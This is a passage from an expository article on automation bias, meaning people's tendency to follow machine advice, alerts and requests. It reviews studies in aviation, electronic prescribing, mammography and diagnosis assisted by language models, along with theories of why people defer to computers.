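# Automation bias and compliance with requests made by computers

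## What automation bias is and what it means to comply with a machine

Automation bias occurs when people use a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves, and so adopt the machine's errors. Psychologists first described it in the 1990s, in work on pilots who use cockpit computers. Researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, hiring offices and other places that use decision support systems, software that advises the person who makes the final decision.

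In a simple case, a junior doctor enters a new patient's medicines into the hospital's electronic prescribing system, and an alert warns of a dangerous interaction involving one of them. The alert is wrong, and the patient needs the medicine. The doctor removes it without opening the drug reference linked in the alert, which shows no such interaction. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, put 120 senior medical students in this position with a simulated system. They told the students beforehand that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and to always check them against the reference.

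A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice or alert, as this doctor does. In the simulation, whenever the system was faulty, it also failed to show an alert for another medicine that really was dangerous for the patient. A prescriber who lets that medicine through because no alert appeared makes an omission error.

A sensible prescriber can make either error. When the alerts in the simulation were right, the students made fewer than half as many prescribing errors as they did without alerts. On a ward where most alerts are right, habitually following them would usually help the patient.

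### Where the term comes from

Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago named automation bias in the 1990s. They defined it as using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, still uses this definition. The wording fits a pilot who reads the computer's message and never looks at the gauges. But in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work, Skitka defines commission errors more widely, to include the pilot who sees a gauge contradict the computer and follows the computer anyway.

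People miss things even without a machine, so Skitka tested whether an automated aid leads to omission errors by comparing students who had one with students who didn't. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while unaided students missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84.

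Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called over-reliance on automation misuse, and argued that it leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the opposite failing, in which people neglect or reject automation that would have helped them. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, gives the example of clinicians who routinely disable or ignore the alarms on monitoring devices. One group can show both failings. The students who obeyed false alerts also overrode correct ones in about one scenario in twelve. A remedy that only makes people warier of machines may therefore replace misuse with disuse.

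### Complacency, trust and reliance

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes that it works. Definitions vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring it, they mostly agree that a person is monitoring a system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. The typical case is an operator watching a process that runs itself. Automation bias can also occur when someone is actively making a decision, as the prescribing doctor is, and the machine's output influences it. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found the bias in people doing one task at a time, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring.

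The two ideas overlap, since an operator who has stopped looking will miss whatever the machine misses. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Goddard lists "automation-induced complacency", "over-reliance on automation" and even "confirmation bias" among the names used for automation bias.

Trust is an attitude towards a machine, and reliance is the behaviour of following its output or leaving a task to it. Over-reliance means following a machine when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Trust does not closely predict reliance. Goddard had 26 British general practitioners prescribe with a simulated advice system and then asked what they thought of it. The four who said they found it unreliable had each changed at least two prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of them had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Skitka's students relied on their aid even though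 they underestimated it, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

Doctors who trusted Goddard's simulator more changed their answers more often, though the difference in harmful changes was too small to rule out chance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites an older finding by Lee and Moray that people go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A survey in which people say they trust computers is therefore weak evidence of what they will do when a computer is wrong.

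### How researchers measure the bias

Agreement with a machine is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose a machine gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 90 of them. Anna accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Ben accepts all 10 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other 10. Both agree with the machine 90 times, but Anna gets every question right and Ben gets 20 wrong. Ten of Ben's errors are commission errors, where he accepted a wrong answer. If he would have got four of those questions wrong without the advice, the advice accounts for only six of the ten errors.

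The cleanest way to measure automation bias is to compare how often people make errors after wrong advice with how often they, or a separate group, make them without advice. Skitka did this for omission errors but not for commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow a directive that doesn't exist. Lyell and colleagues made the comparison for commission errors by counting how often students left out a safe medicine. Students did so in 7.4% of scenarios when there were no alerts and in 64.3% after a false alert.

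Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Some studies compare wrong advice with right advice instead. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This difference combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

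Another method is to ask people for an answer, show them the machine's answer, and let them revise their own. Goddard's doctors changed their prescription in 22.5% of 520 cases, but her analysis counts only changes from right to wrong as automation bias, and those made up 5.2% of all cases. Another 13.1% went from wrong to right, and the remaining changes made the answer neither better nor worse. Direction also matters in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study in which readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. A weakness of this method is that people who have already committed to an answer may defend it, whereas in ordinary work the machine's suggestion often comes first.

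Researchers can also record verification, which means checking a machine's output against other information before acting on it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the logs of the prescribing experiment to measure which students opened the drug reference and for what share of the task they kept it open. With no decision support, students looked up the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of scenarios. When the system was running but failed to flag that medicine, they looked it up in 15.4%. This is good evidence that having the system led students to check less. But checking did not reliably prevent errors. Of the students who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still removed the safe medicine. Time spent on verification therefore captures only one source of error, since some people check and still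 follow the machine.

All of these measures compare a machine's advice with no advice or with better advice, but none compares a machine with a person. That comparison matters for some definitions of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article, describes it as a tendency to follow computer-generated outcomes over human-generated ones. To test the second definition, a researcher has to give people the same wrong advice from a colleague and see whether they follow it less, because a doctor who obeys a false alert might have obeyed a mistaken pharmacist just as readily.

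### Advice, requests and decisions already made

Compliance ordinarily means doing what one is asked to do. People also speak of complying with advice, or with a decision that somebody or something has already made. Nearly all the evidence above concerns advice. A person who receives advice is still free to reject it, and whether the advice is right usually depends on a fact, such as whether two drugs interact.

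Responses to requests and orders are harder to score. When an app asks for access to a phone's contacts, or a station screen tells passengers to move down the platform, there may be nothing to look up, because a request isn't true or false. The person has to judge whether it is reasonable and what the downsides of complying are. The idea of a commission error therefore doesn't fully apply. An experimenter can count how many people comply, but to call any of that compliance over-reliance, they must also argue that people should have refused.

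When a machine has already made a decision, a person can comply by doing nothing. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach showed 260 participants a list of job applicants whom an algorithm had apparently already scored. Participants could edit the scores and ask for changes to the final selection. Among those who saw scores biased against some of the applicants, about 60% did not notice the bias when the researchers asked about it directly. But an unedited score is ambiguous evidence, because the person may have agreed with it, not looked at it, or not wanted the bother of changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

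Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" in a narrower sense. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while it is silent. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors.

How far people should obey a system's alerts and how far they should rely on the absence of an alert depend on different numbers. Suppose a system screens 1,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are dangerous. It flags 40 of the dangerous ones and 60 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40% of its 100 alerts are correct, so a prescriber who obeys them all will cancel 60 safe prescriptions. Of the 900 prescriptions it does not flag, 890 are safe, or nearly 99%. A prescriber using this system should question the alerts but can mostly rely on the absence of one,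 although ten dangerous prescriptions will still get through.

People adjust only roughly to how valid warnings are. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adapted to the warnings' validity but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. The results were also an early hint of the distinction Meyer later drew between compliance and reliance.

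### The claim about empty reasons

A placebic justification is phrased as a reason but adds no information to the request. The standard example comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a stranger asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies".

Together with automation bias, this suggests that people are more likely to comply when a *computer* backs its request with an empty reason, because they are already inclined to defer to computers. This claim has three parts: people over-trust machines, empty reasons raise compliance, and the first effect strengthens the second. The third part could be false even if the first two are true, as these invented compliance rates show.

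| Who asks | No reason | Empty reason | Gain from the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| A computer | 65% | 75% | 10 points |

In the table, people comply more when a computer asks and when they hear an empty reason. But the reason adds ten points whoever asks, so deference to the computer does not strengthen its effect. For the claim to hold, the gain must be larger in the bottom row than in the top one, for example a rise from 65% to 85%. An experimenter can test this only by varying both the source of the request and the reason in the same study. Studies of automation bias seldom vary the reason, and studies of empty reasons seldom compare a machine with a person, so the third part is a hypothesis even where evidence for the other two is good.

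An empty reason could instead increase compliance less when a computer makes the request than when a person does. If people already do what a computer asks without being given a reason, adding an empty one can't raise compliance much.

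## Theories of why people defer to machines

Whether an empty reason makes people more likely to comply with a computer's request depends on why they comply with computers at all. Psychologists have offered four main explanations: people may use the machine's message as a mental shortcut, they may be too occupied with other tasks to check it, they may trust the machine more than its record justifies, or they may feel that it shares the responsibility. Several could apply to the same person at once, but they predict different errors, so experiments can partly distinguish them.

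### The machine's message as a shortcut

Mosier and Skitka argue that people defer to machines because they put as little mental effort into a decision as they can get away with, and a machine makes this easy. A cockpit computer's message is prominent and usually right, and it often comes with a recommendation, so a pilot can act on it without reading the gauges. If this explains commission errors, they should mostly disappear when the contradicting evidence is in plain view. If people instead see the evidence but give it too little weight, they should keep favouring the computer even then.

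Skitka's simulated flights did not show why students followed a computer's wrong directives. The students who had a computer aid knew that their gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not, yet on average they followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Only one student followed none. To find out why, Skitka gave 70 students a written problem in which they were flying a twin-engine plane and heard a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made the choice 18 times, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and with an airport either near or far away.

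Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. Similar problems about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it.

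The scenarios only partly support her. They show that when people are told exactly how reliable a computer is, they don't favour it just for being a computer. But pilots and doctors rarely know those percentages, and the students had no other tasks while they decided. In Lyell's more realistic prescribing experiment, some students failed to check and others checked but still obeyed the false alert. The students in the scenarios also differed in ways that the averages don't show. In the plane problem, the most common individual scores were −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

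In the car and power plant problems, students also tended to side with whichever source called for action. Half of them read that the computer called for stopping the car or shutting down the reactor while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and the other half read the reverse. In the power plant problem, students leaned towards the computer by 0.36 when it called for a shutdown, and towards the gauges by 0.38 when the gauges did. Automated aids mostly tell people to do something, as do requests, so some compliance with machines may come from a preference for action over inaction. That preference would have the same effect if a person made the request.

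### Attention and competing tasks

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposes a single attention-based theory of complacency and automation bias. It reviews experiments and concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who has to steer, talk on the radio and watch an automatic system tends to neglect the system because it seems to need the least help. The theory predicts that people will miss more of a machine's failures as their other work increases.

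*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on when people rely on machines, reports that people whose only job was to monitor an automated system detected almost all of its failures. People who also had other tasks, and whose automation was highly reliable, detected fewer. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and rare failures, to address possible objections that the earlier participants were inexperienced or the failures unrealistically frequent.

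*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of the process that uses a network of simple connected units. The network reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effects of task complexity and of how much the automation's reliability varies. This shows that such a mechanism could produce the findings, though a different one might too.

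The simplest version of the theory is that an automated aid frees attention, which people then use for something else. Skitka's flights are evidence against this. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick, the aided students should have kept the symbol on its target better than the unaided ones. Any improvement in their tracking was not statistically significant, and they did not find the experiment any easier. They also missed more of the unannounced events, which looks more like saving effort than shifting it to another task. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias occurs even in people with a single task, which suggests that competing tasks make the problem worse but are not necessary for it.

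### Trust that does not match reliability

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and depending on that help could leave them worse off. People tend to rely on machines they trust, so they over-rely when they trust a machine more than its abilities justify. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

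Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability, and "resolution" to mean how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose one system is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and a user expects 80% from the first and 85% from the second. The user knows which is better, but will over-rely on the first and under-use the second. Trust can also be more or less specific. A doctor might reasonably trust a prescribing system's warnings about drug interactions but not its advice on doses.

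People can base their trust in a machine on how it has performed, how it works, or what its designers built it to do. New users have no record of its performance, so its purpose can matter most at first. In a study by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in it.

Overtrust can last because people monitor a trusted machine less and so see fewer of its mistakes. Distrust can last too, since someone who has switched a machine off has little chance to see it work. A fault also continues to affect trust after it occurs. In an equation that Lee and Moray fitted to data from a simulated plant, the effect is largest immediately and then diminishes. The equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation.

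The theory predicts that people who think a machine is less reliable will follow it less, and that correcting an inflated estimate will reduce over-reliance. The evidence on individuals is mixed. Skitka's students over-relied on an aid even though they underestimated its reliability. The correlations in her report imply that students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors, as the theory predicts, but she also writes that those who found it most reliable made the fewest errors. In another experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

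Trust and self-confidence together predict people's reliance on a machine better than trust alone. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city, who could use their own knowledge instead, lost more trust in the aid and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar city.

### Responsibility shared with the machine

People who work with a machine may feel that it has taken over part of the job and would share the blame if things went wrong. Psychologists call a similar effect in groups of people social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. If people also loaf when they work with machines, they should check more when they know they will have to answer for the result.

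Skitka's students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 or higher. But she asked them after the flights, and students who had relied on the aid might describe it that way whatever their reason. In a second experiment, she compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs did not make significantly more or fewer errors than the students flying alone. Sharing responsibility could have had no effect, or the benefit of a second observer could have cancelled out the loafing.

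Lee and See describe a study in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared how people hand over control to a machine and to a person. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. People who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand over the pump, but only when they believed they were giving it to a person. The researchers suggested that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep it when they work with a machine.

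If that is right, responsibility is a reason to watch a machine more closely than a colleague. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to neglect help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated one. Both results are some evidence against the idea that people generally defer to machines more than to each other.

### When checking is worth the cost

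None of these explanations settles whether deferring is a mistake. Checking takes time and effort, and someone who checked everything a machine told them would lose much of the benefit of having it. One can treat the decision as a calculation. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that checking catches the error, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as the loss. Checking is worthwhile when

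p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that checking prevents. The cost c includes the mental effort of checking, which Lyell and Coiera call verification complexity. The formula leaves out the possibility that checking leads someone to reject good advice.

Suppose a machine's advice is wrong 2% of the time, checking catches 80% of the errors, and each check costs $2. If a mistake costs $100, checking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $100 = $1.60. That is less than the $2 check, so it is better not to check. If a mistake costs $1,000, checking prevents an average loss of $16 and is well worth it. Checking breaks even when a mistake costs $125.

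The chance that checking catches a mistake, d, depends on the person as well as the source they consult, because some people read the right answer and still follow the machine. Of Lyell's students who opened the reference, 45.9% did this, so their d was about 0.54. If a mistake causes a loss of 150, checking prevents an average loss of 2.4 when d is 0.8, but only about 1.6 when d is 0.54. People who are likely to follow the machine whatever they read therefore have less to gain from checking it.

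The psychologist Neville Moray used reasoning of this kind to question whether complacency is a failing. According to Lee and See, he suggested that operators may monitor automation in a "eutactic" way, balancing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure. An operator who glances at a very reliable system every ten minutes will sometimes miss a fault that begins just after a glance. To show that the operator was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

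In a related argument, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) write that errors with automation may come from complex decision making under uncertainty, though complacency often seems the natural explanation. How people use a computer in such decisions, they say, depends on the case, their skill and the computer's design. A radiologist who can't decide about a faint shadow, for instance, might reasonably dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. The radiologist will sometimes be wrong, but might be wrong more often without the software.

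This is a serious objection to treating every error as evidence of bias, and it applies to a lot of laboratory work. Skitka's students took part for course credit, so L was probably close to zero for them. But some deference would be a mistake even by the standard of the formula:

- People may fail to check more when the stakes rise. Someone who sensibly skips the check when a mistake costs 100 should not also skip it when a mistake costs 1,000.
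- They may underestimate how often the machine is wrong. If they think it errs once in 500 times when it really errs once in 50, then even with 1,000 at stake checking will seem to save only 1.6.
- They may follow the machine when better evidence is already in front of them. Checking then costs almost nothing.
- They may accept advice from a machine that they would have checked if an equally reliable person had given it. Of the mistakes listed here, only this one is specific to machines.

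The students in Skitka's flight experiment thought that about 18% of the computer aid's directives were wrong, and they had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen. Given those beliefs, glancing at the gauges was worthwhile if they minded a mistake more than about six times as much as the effort of a glance. So the students were either biased or didn't much mind making mistakes, and we can't tell which from an experiment without real stakes.

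### Mindlessness, from people to computers

Researchers developed these theories mainly to explain how people take advice from machines and monitor them. Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness, which means responding to the familiar form of a situation without attending to its content, also applies to requests. For example, someone who hears a request followed by "because" may treat whatever comes next as a reason without considering whether it is one.

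Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people follow social rules with computers out of habit, without thinking about whether those rules should apply to a machine. They reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. People also thought that a television set presented as a specialist, such as one that showed only news, had better content than a general one. Nass and Moon rejected the alternative explanations that people believe computers are human or treat them socially on purpose.

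*Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) questions whether mindlessness and anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things, are alternatives. People might treat a computer as human without consciously believing that it is. The experimenters varied how interactive a health website was and whether it had a human-like agent. They found evidence for this unconscious anthropomorphism, which also had implications for how credible users found the site's information.

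Nass and Moon's theory that people apply the same habits to computers as to each other is the most direct link between machines and empty reasons. If the theory is right, people should be more likely to comply with a computer's request when it comes with an empty reason. This prediction is relevant to Liang, Lee and Jang's later work on such requests. But the theory gives no grounds to expect that an empty reason will help a computer *more* than it helps a person.

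On the cognitive reading of mindlessness, people lack the spare attention to notice that a reason is empty. On the motivational reading, they could notice but don't bother because the matter seems unimportant. In the formula, a busy person has a high c, while a person who receives a trivial request has a low L. The motivational reading makes mindlessness look fairly sensible, since a request that takes almost no effort to grant isn't worth thinking hard about.

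The cognitive and motivational readings lead to different predictions in two situations. When someone with plenty of time gets a trivial request, an empty reason should work according to the motivational reading but not the cognitive one. When a busy person gets a serious request, the cognitive reading implies that an empty reason should still work, while the motivational reading implies that the person will stop and think. Langer found that an empty reason helped with a small favour but not with a larger one. This fits the motivational reading better, although a large favour may also catch a busy person's attention.

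To tell these interpretations apart, an experimenter has to vary both how busy people are and how much they stand to lose. In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, Eun-Ju Lee (2010) studied how people respond to flattery from a computer, examining how busy they were, how rational they were, and how human the interface seemed. But a study of flattery doesn't show what people do when they could lose something by complying with a request.

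### What the theories predict for an empty reason

Suppose a shop's website asks a customer for a postcode "because the postcode field must be filled in", and a bank's website asks the customer to approve a payment of £2,000 "because this payment needs approval". Neither reason gives the customer any information, but little is at stake in the first case, while approving the wrong payment would be costly. The table shows how much the empty reason should increase compliance under each theory, compared with the same request from the same machine without a reason. These predictions are inferences from the theories, whose proponents did not all have empty reasons in mind.

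| Explanation | Postcode (low stakes) | Payment (high stakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Little, because most people comply anyway | Little, because people either comply anyway or examine the request and see that the reason is empty |
| Lack of attention, including the cognitive reading of mindlessness | Some, among busy people | Some, among people who are still too busy to think about it |
| Trust | A little, if the reason makes an unfamiliar machine seem well designed | Less, because people need more trust to take a larger risk |
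| Shared responsibility | Little, because there is hardly any blame to avoid | Some, if people feel that the reason gives them an excuse |
| Motivational reading of mindlessness | Some, because nobody bothers to examine the reason | None, because people examine it |

The claim about computers also requires the increase to be larger than it would be for a person, and the shortcut theory suggests the opposite. The responsibility theory could explain a larger increase at high stakes if "the system said it was necessary" is a better excuse than "my colleague said it was necessary". This is less likely if, as Lewandowsky suggests, people keep responsibility when they work with machines. The attention theory could also explain a larger increase if people read a screen less carefully than they listen to a person.

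Trust is a more plausible explanation for why empty reasons make people more likely to comply with computers. Most users can't see how a computer system works, but they know that somebody designed it for a purpose. Customers who read on a bank's website that a payment "needs approval" may suppose that there is a real security requirement. A listener has much less reason to suppose a hidden requirement when a person asks to use the photocopier "because I have to make copies". If trust explains the effect, it should shrink when users learn that there is no hidden requirement, even if they are as busy as before and have just as little to lose.

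## Experiments in which the machine's advice is wrong

Experimenters can test these theories by giving people a machine designed to make mistakes. In the standard design, people do a series of tasks with correct, wrong or no advice, and the experimenters compare how often people make errors in each case.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick helped establish this method in 1999 by comparing students who flew simulated flights with a computer aid to students who flew without one. Mosier and Skitka later studied professional aircrews. Lyell and colleagues report that prompting people to verify the automation's output had little success.

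### False alerts in electronic prescribing

Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students each prescribe for nine fictional patients, three with correct alerts, three with wrong alerts and three with the alerts switched off.

Each case came with a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Wrong alerts flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. Some cases had three medicines to prescribe, others had three plus a dose calculation that interrupted the student, and the rest had eight. The table shows how often students made each kind of error.

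| Error and type of case | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, short | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Omission, short with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Omission, long | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Commission, short | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Commission, short with interruption | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Commission, long | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Compared with no alerts, wrong alerts raised omission errors by 33.3 percentage points in the short cases, 24.5 in the interrupted ones and 26.7 in the long ones. They raised commission errors by 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 points respectively. So the alerts caused nearly all of the commission errors but only about a third of the omission errors, because students missed almost half of the dangerous medicines even without alerts.

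Per 100 cases, students made about 57 errors with no alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones (a single case could produce one error of each kind). By this rough estimate, the alerts would reduce errors overall unless they were wrong in more than about a third of cases. The estimate treats withholding a safe medicine and prescribing a dangerous one as equally bad. It also assumes that students would behave the same way with a more reliable system, which is doubtful, because Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people show more automation bias when a machine is highly accurate.

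The attention theory predicts more errors in the long and interrupted cases, but neither length nor interruptions made automation bias worse. This is weak evidence against the theory. The long cases may not have been hard enough, since students without alerts found the dangerous medicine about as often in them as in short cases, and interrupted students could see the half-finished order on the screen. In a later analysis, Lyell and colleagues report that students who made omission errors experienced less mental load than those who didn't. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it looks more like the students were saving effort than that they were overwhelmed.

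The computer logs also recorded how long students spent reading the drug reference. When they opened it, they read it for 34% of the task time with no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. With wrong alerts, students who made a commission error spent 23.6% of their time on the reference, while those who made no errors spent 29.7%. The difference is about ten seconds in a short case, which typically took 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Reading for longer may have helped, but the experiment didn't control reading time, and more careful or knowledgeable students may have both read more and made fewer errors.

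Some failures of checking had little to do with the computer. When the system failed to warn about the dangerous medicine, 46% of students who opened the page about it still missed the danger, but so did 35% of those who opened the page with no decision support. People often fail to take in what they read, and without an unaided group for comparison, all of these errors would appear to be caused by the computer.

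Lyell's students were beginners, but the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, included experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, nearly as large a drop as among inexperienced ones. Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but mostly to the most experienced radiologists.

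### Doctors and wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a diagnosis along with a fluent argument for it, whereas an alert or a suggested category is a short, fixed message. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what happens when the model's diagnosis is wrong.

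Researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

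Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, although the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If the errors made no difference to the other three, the adjusted drop in the affected cases was about 28 points.

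The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the doctors with flawed recommendations might have done no better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study that did include a baseline. Among its 223 health professionals, correct AI support improved accuracy and wrong support lowered it significantly below baseline.

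How much someone loses from bad advice also depends on how much they could have gained from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the model's responses were biased, the harm described was mostly a large reduction in this benefit. A less experienced doctor who ignored the model to avoid its errors would also have lost the benefit.

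### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people strategically delegate part of a task, as they do with a calculator. Their participants answered seven problems that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

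In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. People consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

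The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. People working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. A better measure is how much wrong advice lowered accuracy. The table shows this for the first study and for the third, in which some participants received money and feedback.

| Study and condition | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
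|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points. This average includes problems on which people never opened the chat, so the effect when they did open it was probably larger. But we can't estimate that effect simply by comparing users with non-users, because people who ask for help may be those who would have struggled without it.

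The second study, with 485 people, tested the effect of time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered accuracy, but people who consulted the assistant did not follow its wrong answers more often (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). Checking was less useful under the limit because people who rejected a wrong answer had more trouble finding the right one.

In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they were right. When they asked the machine for an answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave conclude that money and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it.

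The accuracy figures complicate this conclusion. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points without money and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. People who tried harder did better on every kind of problem, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy by no less. The unaided figures come from only one problem per person, so the increase from 12 to 19 may not be real.

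The term "surrender" is also a problem. When people consulted an assistant that was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classified all of these cases as surrender. Some of these people may have thought about the assistant's rationale and found it convincing, and others may have reached the same wrong answer themselves. Lyell logged which students opened the reference and for how long. Without a similar record of checking, we can't tell uncritical acceptance from an honest mistake.

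### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on whether AI advice affects people's willingness to decline to answer a question when they don't know the answer. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and a language model that nearly always got them wrong.

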